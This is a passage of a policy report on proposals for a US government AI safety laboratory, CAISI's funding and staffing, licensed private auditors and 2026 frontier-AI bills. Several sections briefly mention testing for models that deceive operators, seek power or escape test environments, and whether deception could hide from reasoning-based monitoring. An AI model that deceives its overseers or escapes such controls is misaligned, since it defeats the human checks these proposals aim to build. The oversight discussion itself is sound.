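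A pause in the US alone would not stop developers abroad. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind and has talked of an international CERN for AI, said that a pause by one country or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees" (quoted on the blog New Savanna, 2026).

Much therefore depends on the size of the project's lead. Schneier and Sanders say Chinese and open-source models are only a few months behind the best American ones. MacAskill thinks that pausing for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable, and that pooling several countries' resources could lengthen the lead. He would accept AGI arriving earlier in exchange for more control over when to stop and start. That is a reasonable trade if the project actually stops, but officials who had justified the expense as a way to beat China would find it hard to stop.

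### Whether companies would join

Brundage hopes companies would join voluntarily to avoid harsher regulation or nationalization, to win contracts and to gain prestige. One company could start by committing 1 percent of its computing power and raise its share as others matched it. Companies could also promise to take part only if enough others did. He suspects they would need an antitrust exemption.

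Hammond would rely on compulsion but does not identify a law that allows it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the Defense Production Act might let the president control the supply of essential materials and require companies to accept defense contracts. The government could then take so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. Experts dispute whether it could do this without approval from Congress or the courts.

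Companies may also object to the terms rather than to working with the government. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department was over the company's bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, as Dubach recounts in *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*. The department labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026, and OpenAI announced a deal the same day to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. A civilian project with firm limits on military use might therefore attract some companies that would refuse a defense project.

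Even without a laboratory, the government can stop a company from offering a model. According to Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, it chose export controls against Anthropic's Fable because they were the strongest tool available at short notice. But Hammond's project would need researchers to cooperate and share their best ideas, which an order can't guarantee.

### What a smaller laboratory could keep

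A laboratory that only studied models trained by others could still serve most of Hammond's fourth function, providing access for outside scientists. Interpretability researchers need a model's weights and enough computing power to experiment on them, and who paid for the training matters little to them. The developer would, however, have to agree to provide the weights or very deep access.

Secure data centers would also be useful on a much smaller scale. Staff could test risky models behind an air gap and retrain smaller ones to misbehave. But they would miss dangers that appeared during a company's training run or when its employees first used the model, and they could not stop a run elsewhere.

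The laboratory could still receive companies' plans in confidence and help them agree on safety protocols. Forcing them to cooperate would require legal authority, which a laboratory of any size would not automatically have. A government cloud could run existing models on sensitive data and adapt them to agencies' needs, but it would offer less protection against corporate power if companies still supplied the models.

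The government could not get an early look at models too large to sell by working at a small scale. It would have to pay for frontier training and risk creating a dangerous system before anyone else did.

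## The case for a larger government institute and licensed private auditors

The main alternative to a new laboratory is to strengthen CAISI inside the Commerce Department and let private auditors do much of the checking. This is much more modest than building a government facility to train frontier models. Supporters disagree about how much to rely on CAISI and how much on auditors. The CAISI+ memo would rely almost entirely on government staff. The Great American AI Act, a House draft from June 2026, would have CAISI license private auditors and review their reports. Both would take the place of a new laboratory, although CAISI+ would have its own research staff and a secure computing facility.

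### The three functions of CAISI+

The CAISI+ memo, written for the Federation of American Scientists by a policy fellow, argues that the government cannot yet judge the most dangerous models for itself. It cites evaluations that could not rule out that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 would help a novice make a biological weapon. CAISI+ would stay within NIST and have separate directorates for model evaluation, emergency response and safety research.

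The evaluation staff would build systems to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, signs that a model deceives people or seeks power, and ways someone could turn it into a weapon. According to the memo, even people who doubt particular AI risks often support better evaluations, since good tests could also show that a risk is small.

The emergency staff would warn the president and the National Security Council, the president's main forum for security policy. Congress would make the director of CAISI+ the government's principal adviser on AI risks, with authority to:

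- put assessments of AI threats in the President's Daily Brief, the daily intelligence summary
- call emergency meetings of the council's senior committees
- contact the national security adviser directly
- issue "Critical AI Threat Warnings" through channels like those used for terrorism.

This would be unusual access for the head of an office inside a standards agency. Suppose an evaluator found that a model due for release the next day could shut down a power grid. The finding would normally pass through NIST and the Commerce Secretary's office before it reached the White House, and a direct channel could save days. An FFRDC could not easily take on this job, because the director would be summoning senior officials rather than just advising them.

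CAISI+ would need good information to issue reliable warnings, but it would start with no power to demand a model from a developer. It would depend on CAISI's voluntary agreements, which staff would extend to cover emergencies. The memo asks White House offices to study whether existing emergency laws are enough and to report any gaps to Congress. The offices would consider a system for reporting incidents, backed by subpoenas, like the one the National Transportation Safety Board uses to investigate accidents. They would also consider a right to test models and powers to oversee large computing systems.

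The research directorate would carry out and fund work on alignment, control and security. The memo argues that companies would benefit too, because customers would trust AI more and because a catastrophe could damage the whole industry, as the Three Mile Island reactor accident damaged nuclear power. Technical researchers, including people who design evaluations, would make up 40 to 60 percent of the staff.

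CAISI+ would therefore do much of the same work as NAIL, but with civil servants instead of a contractor's employees. Congress would authorize it for five years at first, the Government Accountability Office would assess it after three, and the National Academies would study whether its science was rigorous.

### A small cluster with very high security

CAISI+ would need only 128 to 512 advanced graphics processors for its most sensitive tests. By comparison, Meta used 16,000 to train its Llama 3.1 405B model, and xAI's Colossus cluster had 200,000 when the memo came out.

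The Federation of American Scientists took the range from other researchers' idea for a "Trusted AI Verification and Evaluation Cluster," so it is an informed guess. The range seems reasonable for examining the internals of one model, but it might be too low for tests that run thousands of agents together, like those Generous and colleagues proposed for Los Alamos.

Security would be much harder to provide than computing power. Some evaluations need a model's weights, so CAISI+ would have to keep a copy, which a foreign government could try to steal from the United States government instead of from the company. Tests involving nuclear weapons design would make the site an even more attractive target.

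The memo therefore calls for an air-gapped facility to defend against attacks by nation-states. The facility would meet "Security Level-5," a standard RAND outlined for protecting model weights. According to Gladstone AI, a consulting firm the memo cites, neither existing data centers nor AI companies are secure enough. Engineers would have to do new security research before they could finish the building. For less sensitive work, CAISI+ would use the Energy Department's computers under a formal partnership.

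The memo sets out this schedule:

| Time from the start | Main steps |
|---|---|
| 0–6 months | Borrow classified computing from the Energy Department's laboratories, begin security research and procurement, find initial money and agree on emergency access to models |
| 6–12 months | Use special hiring powers, sign agreements with other agencies and set up the warning channel |
| 12–18 months | Start building the secure facility, begin all three functions and recruit 80 to 150 technical staff |
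| After 18 months | Reach full capacity |

This timeline looks too optimistic. Construction of the facility would start no earlier than month 12, yet CAISI+ is supposed to reach full capacity soon after month 18, and no facility of this kind exists yet. According to the memo, CAISI+ could not safely hold model weights without one, which would severely limit its evaluations.

The interim arrangement has a similar problem, because staff would run sensitive evaluations on the Energy Department's classified computers, and the memo says existing data centers are not secure enough to prevent theft of model weights. Staff could reduce the risk by running only tests that do not require a copy of the weights.

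CAISI+ was meant to reach full capacity by early 2027. By mid-2026 that deadline could not be met, because CAISI's appropriation was still $15 million a year, less than a quarter of the lowest operating budget proposed for CAISI+.

### Bills that would write CAISI into law

The executive branch created CAISI, and a future administration could close it. Members of Congress have been trying since 2024 to establish it in law.

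In July 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee approved the first Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have established the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, within NIST. In September, the House Science Committee approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have set up a similar NIST center under a different name. Both bills relied on voluntary cooperation from companies, and neither became law.

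Senator Todd Young and three colleagues introduced a new version of the Senate bill, S. 3952, in February 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would give NIST's director 90 days to establish the center inside the institute. The center would help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI.

The center would assess AI systems using public information or information that companies chose to provide. Its staff would catalog the tests that industry and universities already use and find out whether those tests work. They would also support red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and set up "blue teams" to recommend fixes. Other duties, such as working on watermarks for AI-generated content and compiling a list of occupations that need more training, are further from frontier safety.

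S. 3952 would not create a laboratory. The center would coordinate with NIST's existing laboratories, and the bill includes a program for testbeds shared by several agencies. NIST and the Energy Department would also have a joint testbed, but for discovering new materials.

The House's AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, had five Republican and two Democratic cosponsors, according to AIP. Its most distinctive provision calls for a study of whether the center should move elsewhere in the Commerce Department or become a separate agency.

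Whether the center should be part of NIST or a separate agency would depend on what Congress wanted it to do. NIST is well suited to developing measurements with companies, because companies do not expect it to punish them. If the center had to discipline those companies, some might share less with NIST as a whole. A separate agency would avoid that problem but lose daily contact with NIST's scientists.

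The Great American AI Act would give the center some of those regulatory duties. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the draft incorporates text from S. 3952. S. 3952 puts the center "within the Institute," but the draft has the Commerce Secretary establish it and appoint its director, and the provision creating the center does not require it to stay in NIST.

### Auditors licensed by CAISI

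In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which would give CAISI weaker versions of all three CAISI+ functions. The center would evaluate American and foreign AI systems and conduct research on advanced AI. Its director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council but could not convene the council's committees.

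The biggest change would be a system of private auditors, which the draft calls independent verification organizations. It would work as follows:

1. An organization applies to CAISI with a plan that sets out its tests, its audit methods and how it will keep up with new technology.
2. CAISI's director grants a license after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate.
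3. Each large frontier developer hires a licensed auditor within a year of the law's passage and has an audit every six months. A developer is "large" if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.
4. The developer gives the auditor unredacted records and access to staff and systems. It can impose narrow rules to protect trade secrets.
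5. The auditor reports to CAISI on whether the developer is obeying the law and its own safety plan, and whether that plan is good enough.
6. The developer tells CAISI how it will respond, and the auditor signs an opinion on whether the response is adequate.

An auditor would have seven days to tell CAISI after learning that an earlier finding no longer held, for instance because a model had gained a new ability. The director could order extra audits, suspend an auditor's license or refer a case to the Attorney General. Developers that broke the draft's transparency rules would face fines of up to $1 million a day.

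These audits would differ from evaluations because an auditor could spend much of its time on a company's management, checking who can stop a release or whether staff followed the company's procedures. The draft requires applicants to describe their benchmarks and metrics but lets them propose how much model testing they will do.

Rep. Lori Trahan's office argued in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that private auditors are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" and can use the same kinds of technology as the companies they check. Andrew Freedman, the chief executive of Fathom, said in an endorsement published by Capitol Releases that fixed rules cannot keep up with AI. He called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who answer for real-world outcomes.

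The market for private audits may be too small. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses a plan from OpenAI, counts roughly five frontier companies. If each had two audits a year, the market would be about ten audits annually, and losing a single client could put an auditor out of business. The paper also notes that the private assessors would have to start from scratch. It suggests that government assessments might be both faster and more independent at this scale.

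Auditors would also need to make judgments that are partly political. Under the draft, a company's precautions are acceptable if the expected benefits of its model outweigh the catastrophic risk. The draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in certain ways. An auditor might have to weigh a model's value for discovering drugs against a small chance that it would help a terrorist. Two honest auditors could easily disagree, and neither would have special authority to decide for the public. The Commerce Secretary could write rules on risk thresholds, which would help if they were specific.

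The draft gives the private auditors a right to see inside the companies, but for CAISI's own assessments of AI systems it refers to public information, voluntary disclosures and the auditors' reports. If the director doubted a report, the remedy would be to make the developer get another audit. CAISI might therefore rely mainly on the auditors it was supposed to supervise for what it knew about a model.

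A confidentiality clause adds to the difficulty by barring every level of government from regulating an activity using information that companies give CAISI about it under CAISI's general duties. Those duties include receiving audit results and referring cases to the Attorney General. Congress would need to make clear that the ban does not cover audits, or a company could argue that its own audit could not be used against it.

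The draft also authorizes $100 million a year for only three years, after which the center's legal authority would end. Since the first audits could come a year after passage, CAISI might have only two years to learn whether the system worked. It could charge auditors and large developers fees to cover its costs, which would reduce its need for annual appropriations but make it more dependent on those companies.

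In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance as written because it would override so many state AI laws.

### Letting someone else choose the auditor

Under the draft, a developer would hire its own auditor. CAISI would write rules on conflicts of interest and collect information about auditors' funding, but an auditor that wanted to keep a client would still have a reason to be lenient. It could do so without lying, by accepting a weak explanation or spending less time on the tests most likely to embarrass the company.

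A proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists would address this by creating a clearinghouse, a central body to "neutrally mediate the assignment of auditors to audits," so companies would no longer pick their own auditors. If Congress combined the clearinghouse with licensing, CAISI could decide which auditors were qualified and the clearinghouse could choose among them for each audit.

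Having a clearinghouse assign auditors would weaken the link between a friendly report and the next contract. It would do less about a shortage of auditors, because a random choice between two organizations offers little protection if both depend on the same few companies. Assigning auditors by expertise would narrow the choice further, since an organization good at testing for cyberattacks may know little about biology. A new auditor would also need time to learn how a company works, so changing auditors every six months would be wasteful, and a term of two or three years would probably be better.

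Private audits may begin before Congress decides on any of these proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, reported that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force, had given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors.

### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI

In July, Obernolte and several colleagues turned part of the Great American AI Act into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that large frontier developers would have to publish transparency reports and undergo independent audits. The requirements would vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

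By December, there were three serious proposals for regulating frontier models: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Hashim and colleagues found that all three had the same basic structure, in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would establish a system of evaluations and the government could block dangerous models.

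The proposals differ on who would perform the evaluations. FRONTIER and MONITOR would both rely on independent verification organizations. FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards, so its auditors could not hold a company to one. MONITOR would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, though the government's decision would depend heavily on what private testers found.

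The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before release and before employees begin using them internally. Testing before internal use matters because a model can cause harm before any customer sees it, for instance by escaping from a test environment or helping to build a more dangerous successor. A private auditor who visited twice a year could easily miss such a model.

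The sponsors published an outline on November 19 and, according to Targeted News Service, a full discussion draft on December 2. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs said that "no industry gets to police itself." She described civil penalties for violations and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. Maloy, the only Republican among the three, said the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes."

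Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities, limit the resources used to develop them, and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. They consider SAFE AI the strongest of the three bills but criticize its timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

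They mention no new laboratory in any of the three bills and no task for an existing one. Any laboratory work would therefore probably depend on how Commerce used its general powers. For example, Commerce could ask the Energy Department's nuclear experts to help the SAFE AI evaluators, much as they already help CAISI.

### Cantwell's division of work

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would use both government and private testers. In February she cosponsored S. 3952, which takes a voluntary approach. Her October framework goes much further and calls for enforceable NIST standards for models that could cause catastrophic harm. No covered model should be released until an independent audit confirms that it meets those standards, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier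 AI* (2026).

A committee aide explained in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) how government and private testers might divide the work. Tests of whether a model can help design a biological or nuclear weapon might need the government's national security experts. Private testers might have the expertise to test whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments.

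The first part makes sense because much knowledge of nuclear weapons is secret. The second part is more debatable. CAISI+ would have its own staff test for deception and power-seeking, and the government would be in a weak position if it had to trust outsiders on whether an AI system was escaping human control. But the aide was giving examples rather than fixed categories, and the framework calls for continuous testing by both groups. The framework contains no legislative text, and the aide said enforcement would be settled later.

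*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have the Energy Department's laboratories work with NIST and with defense, intelligence and health agencies to set hazard levels for AI. Each level would come with required safeguards, as biosafety levels do for research on dangerous germs. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Independent examiners would then work inside AI companies, as in federal oversight of large banks and nuclear power plants.

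| Proposal | Who would check the models | Main requirement | Role for a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Private verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards | None reported |
| MONITOR Act | Private verification organizations | Approval before release | None reported |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet government standards | None reported |
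| Cantwell's framework | Government and private testers | Independent audit before release | None specified, though NIST writes the standards |
| *A Safety and Security Framework* | Independent examiners inside companies | Safeguards that match the hazard level | Energy Department laboratories help set the levels |

### Regulatory power and the research behind it

A new research laboratory could not replace a regulator. A regulator has to decide how much risk is acceptable, order companies to fix problems and, under some of these bills, keep models off the market. These are inherently governmental functions, so an FFRDC's staff could not perform them. A company that loses a large investment because of such a decision should also be able to challenge an accountable official.

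Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, called in a September letter to the Senate for binding safety standards set by the government rather than by AI companies. They argued that companies had released products that endangered users and had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They also objected that voluntary disclosure lets companies decide how much to reveal.

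The letter also called for mandatory, independent audits but did not require government employees to carry them out. The argument for using only government staff is strongest for setting and enforcing rules. An outside organization can run a test well if it is independent and a federal official can check the result.

However, a regulator would have to acquire the expertise to check the result. Under the Great American AI Act, CAISI's director would have to find that every element of an auditor's plan was adequate before granting a license, and revoke the license if new technology made the auditor's methods obsolete. If an applicant proposed to detect deception by reading a model's written reasoning, the director would need to know whether a model could deceive without its reasoning showing it. The draft allows expert panels, which could advise on what researchers already knew but would be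 much less useful if nobody had done the experiments.

The same need arises under the SAFE AI Act. CAISI could not enforce a limit on how quickly models improve without a reliable way to measure the improvement, and companies would have an incentive to look for a measure that made their progress seem slow. Government evaluators inside a company would also need good tests. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly argues that the requirement in OpenAI's plan to assess models before release would be only as effective as CAISI's staff and tools allowed.

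Private auditors are unlikely to fill this gap on their own. An auditor with an unusually good test could use it to win clients, so it would have little reason to publish the method for competitors to copy. Auditors would also have little reason to spend years finding out that a popular test does not work. CAISI could require auditors to share their methods, but it would still need people who could try to reproduce them.

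None of this proves that the research must take place in a new laboratory. CAISI+ would have its own research directorate, and the Energy Department's laboratories could supply some of the knowledge about weapons. NAIL would give the research to a contractor supervised by CAISI and leave regulatory decisions to federal employees. In that respect, a laboratory is less of a rival to a regulator than the debate suggests. Congress could pass any of the late 2026 bills and still have Commerce set up a laboratory. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that opening an FFRDC would take 12 to 18 months, about as long as most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take to begin.

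## Whom a laboratory could hire and what it would cost

The main practical argument for a contractor-run laboratory is that it could hire people the civil service cannot. The NAIL memo from the Federation of American Scientists says that new PhDs at AI companies often receive twice the pay cap that applies to the vast majority of federal employees, and that senior researchers receive five times the cap or more. These figures are for total compensation, which at AI companies often includes shares as well as salary.

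### The pay gap in dollars

The memo does not state the cap in dollars, but NIST's hiring plans give a rough idea of it. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST requests funding for 34 new posts at CAISI. It budgets $143,913 a year for most of the scientists and engineers and $169,279 for the ten most senior, so the cap is presumably at least $169,279. If it were exactly that, a new PhD in industry would receive about $339,000 and a senior researcher about $846,000. The real amounts are probably higher.

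Two of the posts are for senior specialists in cyber offense, one at each salary. Someone who can work out how a frontier model might break into a network could probably earn several times as much at the company that built the model.

Agencies have some ways around the ordinary hiring and pay rules. The CAISI+ memo from the Federation of American Scientists lists direct hiring, which skips parts of the usual competition, and the "excepted service," which covers jobs outside the standard hiring system. It also lists retention bonuses and the separate pay scales for senior technical experts. The first two mainly speed up hiring. The others raise pay but are unlikely to close a fivefold gap, and the memo says only that these tools "may help."

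NIST plans to make little use of the higher pay scales. It puts all 34 posts in its ordinary pay bands and asks for no increase in the budget line that would normally cover bonuses. It could probably offer a few people more than it plans to, but still much less than industry.

A contractor can set its own salaries, but federal law limits how much of an employee's pay the government will reimburse, and the contractor would have to cover anything above that limit. The NAIL memo does not discuss this limit.

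The memo also points out that top researchers may own shares in AI companies, which makes it harder for the government to employ them. A contractor could hire them more easily, but would still have to keep anyone with a stake in a company away from tests of that company's models. The laboratory might therefore hire an excellent cyber specialist who could not work on the model that most needed testing.

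According to the memo, many top people in industry have looked for university jobs "despite drastically lower salaries" because they want more freedom in their research. If so, NAIL could recruit good scientists without matching industry pay. But this weakens the case for using a contractor, because NIST could offer its own scientists time for research and the right to publish. NAIL's advantage would then be quick hiring and protected research time more than high salaries.

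### CAISI and its British counterpart

CAISI has already hired some of the people the government is said to be unable to recruit. Paul Christiano, who previously led model alignment work at OpenAI, is its head of AI safety. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the center, though small, is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

Keeping people has been harder. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after Burns started as CAISI's director. ABC News reported that the next director resigned after a few months and that other people also left. Higher pay would not have prevented Burns's removal, and a researcher with a secure position elsewhere might reasonably hesitate to join CAISI after these departures.

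NIST's staffing figures cover all its AI work, not only CAISI's. In fiscal 2026 the agency had 93 AI posts and expected to fill the equivalent of 82 full-time jobs. The year before, it had 81 posts and the equivalent of 67 full-time employees, which left about 17 percent of the capacity unfilled. The shortfall across all of NIST's research programs was also about 17 percent, so AI posts were apparently no harder to fill than posts in chemistry or physics. This is weak evidence against the memo's claim, because the figures do not show whether NIST hired the candidates it most wanted.

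The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute is a better test because it is also a government body. According to Transformer, it has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding. ABC News puts CAISI's budget at about one eighth of the British institute's. The ratios differ because Transformer counts CAISI's funding as $15 million, including part of a loan, while ABC News counts only the $10 million from Congress. Both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. The British government initially gave the institute £100 million, or about $125 million.

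The British institute, which is larger, also seems to have produced more. OpenAI's published safety information for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the institute found, but neither company lists any from CAISI. The institute has also attracted people with influence in government. Its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, and its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI.

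The British example is good evidence that a well-funded government office can recruit people who know how to test frontier models, but it does not prove that an American office could do so under American pay rules. The British institute also has nearly twice as much money per employee as CAISI, if Transformer's ratios are right. Some of the extra money may go to better salaries and some to computing, but the ratios do not separate the two.

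### The budgets side by side

The designs differ in cost by a factor of ten or more. The per-person figures in this table are the report's own calculations and cover all spending, including equipment and outside contracts.

| Body or plan | Money | Staff | Cost per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan | Part of NIST's 93 AI posts | Not calculated |
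| Expansion of CAISI requested for fiscal 2027 | $16 million more | 34 posts, or 25 full-time equivalents in the first year | $642,000 |
| TACK, the prototype of NAIL | A few tens of millions a year | Dozens | $600,000, assuming $30 million and 50 people |
| Software Engineering Institute, the comparison for full NAIL | About $130 million a year | About 700 | $186,000 |
| Liu's plan for defense centers | $20 million to $50 million a year after the first | 38 to 58 staff-years | $526,000 to $862,000 |
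| CAISI+ | $155 million to $275 million for setup, then $67 million to $155 million a year | 80 to 150 technical staff | $838,000 to $1.03 million per technical employee |

The NAIL memo does not propose a budget for the full laboratory. It cites the Software Engineering Institute only for comparison, and the institute's figures are approximate.

### Why the full laboratory could not pay industry rates

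The Software Engineering Institute's $130 million budget works out to about $186,000 for each of its 700 people, which has to cover salaries, benefits, offices, travel and computers. NIST expects pay and benefits alone to average about $203,000 per full-time employee in the new CAISI posts. A 700-person AI laboratory with the institute's budget could not match NIST's pay, let alone OpenAI's.

If the laboratory instead spent its whole $130 million on compensation at the industry rates estimated above, it could employ about 384 new PhDs or 154 senior researchers, but it would have no money left for support staff or computing. If it spent as much per person as NIST plans to spend on the CAISI expansion, including equipment and outside contracts, it could have a staff of about 200. A staff of 700 at that rate would cost about $450 million a year.

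But a laboratory would not need to pay everyone like a senior researcher. Twenty people at $846,000 each would cost about $17 million, or 13 percent of the budget. They could lead the main research groups while lower-paid engineers and recent graduates ran most of the tests. The hiring argument for an FFRDC is strongest for a small group like this. The operator would have to persuade the other staff to accept salaries several times smaller than their leaders', and the memo contains no proposal for doing so.

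TACK would come closer to industry pay. If it spent half of its $30 million budget on compensation, its 50 people would average $300,000 each. That would not be enough to hire a team of famous researchers, but it would be competitive with many industry jobs. Commerce might therefore get more from the contractor model by keeping the laboratory small, at least until Congress is willing to fund a large one.

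The table overstates CAISI+'s funding per person because it counts only technical employees. Its range also pairs the lowest budget with the smallest staff and the highest with the largest. If technical researchers made up half the staff, which is the middle of the planned range, CAISI+ would have 160 to 300 people and $419,000 to $517,000 per person, still more than twice the Software Engineering Institute's figure. CAISI+ could not spend much of the difference on higher salaries because its employees would be civil servants, so the money would go mainly to computing, security and outside research.

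NIST's request for a $16 million increase for CAISI gives an idea of what a smaller sum might buy. NIST would spend $11 million on rapid tests of new models and $5 million on research and published evaluations. With the increase, it expects to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 instead of four, and 12 instead of five by 2029. The increase works out to about $4 million for each extra report in 2027, but it would also fund work that NIST does not publish, so each evaluation would cost less than that.

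### Computing and secure buildings

Computing would add relatively little to the cost of NAIL if it studied models that companies had already trained. The Federation of American Scientists expects computing for evaluations and experiments to cost millions of dollars a year, depending on the size of the effort. Training an industry-scale model from scratch could cost tens or hundreds of millions. For TACK, even $5 million a year of computing would take up a sixth of a $30 million budget. That $5 million could instead pay about 15 new PhDs at the industry rate estimated above.

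NAIL could buy its own processors or rent them through a cloud service. Renting would suit a prototype because Commerce would not be left with aging chips if it closed TACK after a few years. Renting would be less suitable for tests that use classified information or a company's unreleased weights.

Secure computing makes CAISI+ expensive to start. The setup estimate begins at $155 million, which is about $300,000 per processor even with 512 processors, the most the plan calls for. The chips themselves cost much less than that. The estimate covers more than computing, but much of it probably reflects how hard it is to build a facility that could resist an attack by a foreign government.

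The Federation of American Scientists compares this with the Energy Department, where a standard supercomputing facility costs $400 million to $600 million to build. The Oak Ridge computing center costs about $200 million to $300 million a year to run. CAISI+ would therefore need a much smaller but much better protected computer than the national laboratories have. Using the Energy Department's machines for less sensitive work would save money, but Commerce would have to accept the Energy Department's schedule.

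NIST would also need to find space for a larger staff. The CAISI+ memo cites a report that the agency's offices are "crumbling." An FFRDC's operator might already have a campus, which would help a university such as Carnegie Mellon compete for the contract.

### What Congress has paid so far

Congress has kept CAISI's funding roughly level since the center began. It allowed NIST up to $10 million for the center in fiscal 2024, according to FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*. NIST's total budget fell by nearly 12 percent that year. Representatives Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte asked for another $10 million but did not get it.

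President Trump signed the law funding CAISI for 2026 on January 23, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). The law's explanatory statement directs NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement. Of that, "up to $10,000,000" may go to CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. Congress set no minimum for CAISI within that total, so it protected CAISI's funding less than NIST's AI work in general. NIST's own budget request puts CAISI's base funding slightly higher, at $11 million.

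The rest of CAISI's money comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for technology projects across the government and committed $10 million to the center in July 2024. The fund's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future* lists a repayment status of 20 percent, which makes the money closer to a loan than to the one-time grant Stevens called it. The same page shows that NIST had received all the money and committed $6.2 million of it. Stevens said that AI safety needed "consistent and sufficient appropriations." The fund's money is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff, because their salaries would continue after it ran out.

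The administration asked for a much larger CAISI budget in fiscal 2027. NIST's formal request was for $27 million, while a June presentation by NIST (2026) listed $28 million. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) offered up to $15 million in its report on the spending bill. That money would also have to fund a NIST grant program for securing AI chips and checking where they are, so the increase for model testing could be quite small. The Senate committee prepared its own version of the bill, and the two chambers would have to agree on a final amount.

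In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than 20 other organizations asked House appropriators to increase funding for NIST and CAISI, but did not name an amount. The signers included Carnegie Mellon, which runs the Software Engineering Institute, as well as think tanks, safety groups and the software company Workday. Bills in Congress would authorize $20 million or $100 million for CAISI but would not supply the money.

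### Who would pay for a larger laboratory

An appropriation is the only realistic source for most of NAIL's or CAISI+'s budget. If the money came out of NIST's existing funds, the laboratory would compete with the agency's other research. The administration's 2027 request would cut NIST's laboratory programs from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, and AI is the only research area that would grow. Quantum science would get $29.5 million less, and biotechnology $20.4 million less, than the cost of keeping them at their current level. A $130 million AI laboratory would take almost 18 percent of the $729.2 million.

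Moving money within the department would also be difficult, although the CAISI+ memo suggests starting this way and TACK might be small enough to fund from existing programs. Federal Budget IQ reports that the 2026 law limits agencies' freedom to reallocate resources and protects the programs named in the explanatory statement from cuts unless the appropriations committees approve. Commerce could sign an agreement for a laboratory without an act of Congress, but it would probably still need consent from a few members of Congress to pay for one.

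Other agencies could buy some of the work. If the Defense Department sent NAIL the evaluations that Liu wants defense centers to do, the $20 million to $50 million a year would cover most or all of TACK's costs. The Department of Homeland Security might pay for tests related to infrastructure, and agencies that buy AI might pay for help comparing products. This income would make the laboratory less dependent on one part of the budget.

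Orders from other agencies would also shape the laboratory's work. An agency that pays for a cyber test wants the result of that test, and may not care whether the method predicts how a model will behave in a hospital. A laboratory that depended mainly on such orders would struggle to fund the long-term measurement research that Commerce is supposed to need from it. It would also struggle to promise a scientist three years of support if its largest customer could leave after one. Commerce could avoid these problems by paying for a permanent core staff itself and using other agencies' money for additional projects.

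The third possibility is philanthropy through the proposed NIST Foundation. The NAIL memo proposes that the foundation work alongside the laboratory, while the CAISI+ memo treats it as a fallback if Congress provides too little money.

A foundation might be most useful for hiring. It could pay for fellowships that let university or industry researchers spend a year or two on government problems, and even a few fellows could considerably help an office as small as CAISI. It could also fund a test that several agencies wanted but none had budgeted for. Foundation money would be a poor way to pay permanent staff, because donors change their priorities.

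Private donations could also create conflicts of interest. Much of the private money available for AI research comes from people who made their fortunes in technology, and some of them own shares in companies whose models the laboratory would test. A foundation could refuse those gifts or exclude donors from decisions about testing, but it would then have less to spend.

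## Whether a laboratory would be independent of the White House and of AI companies

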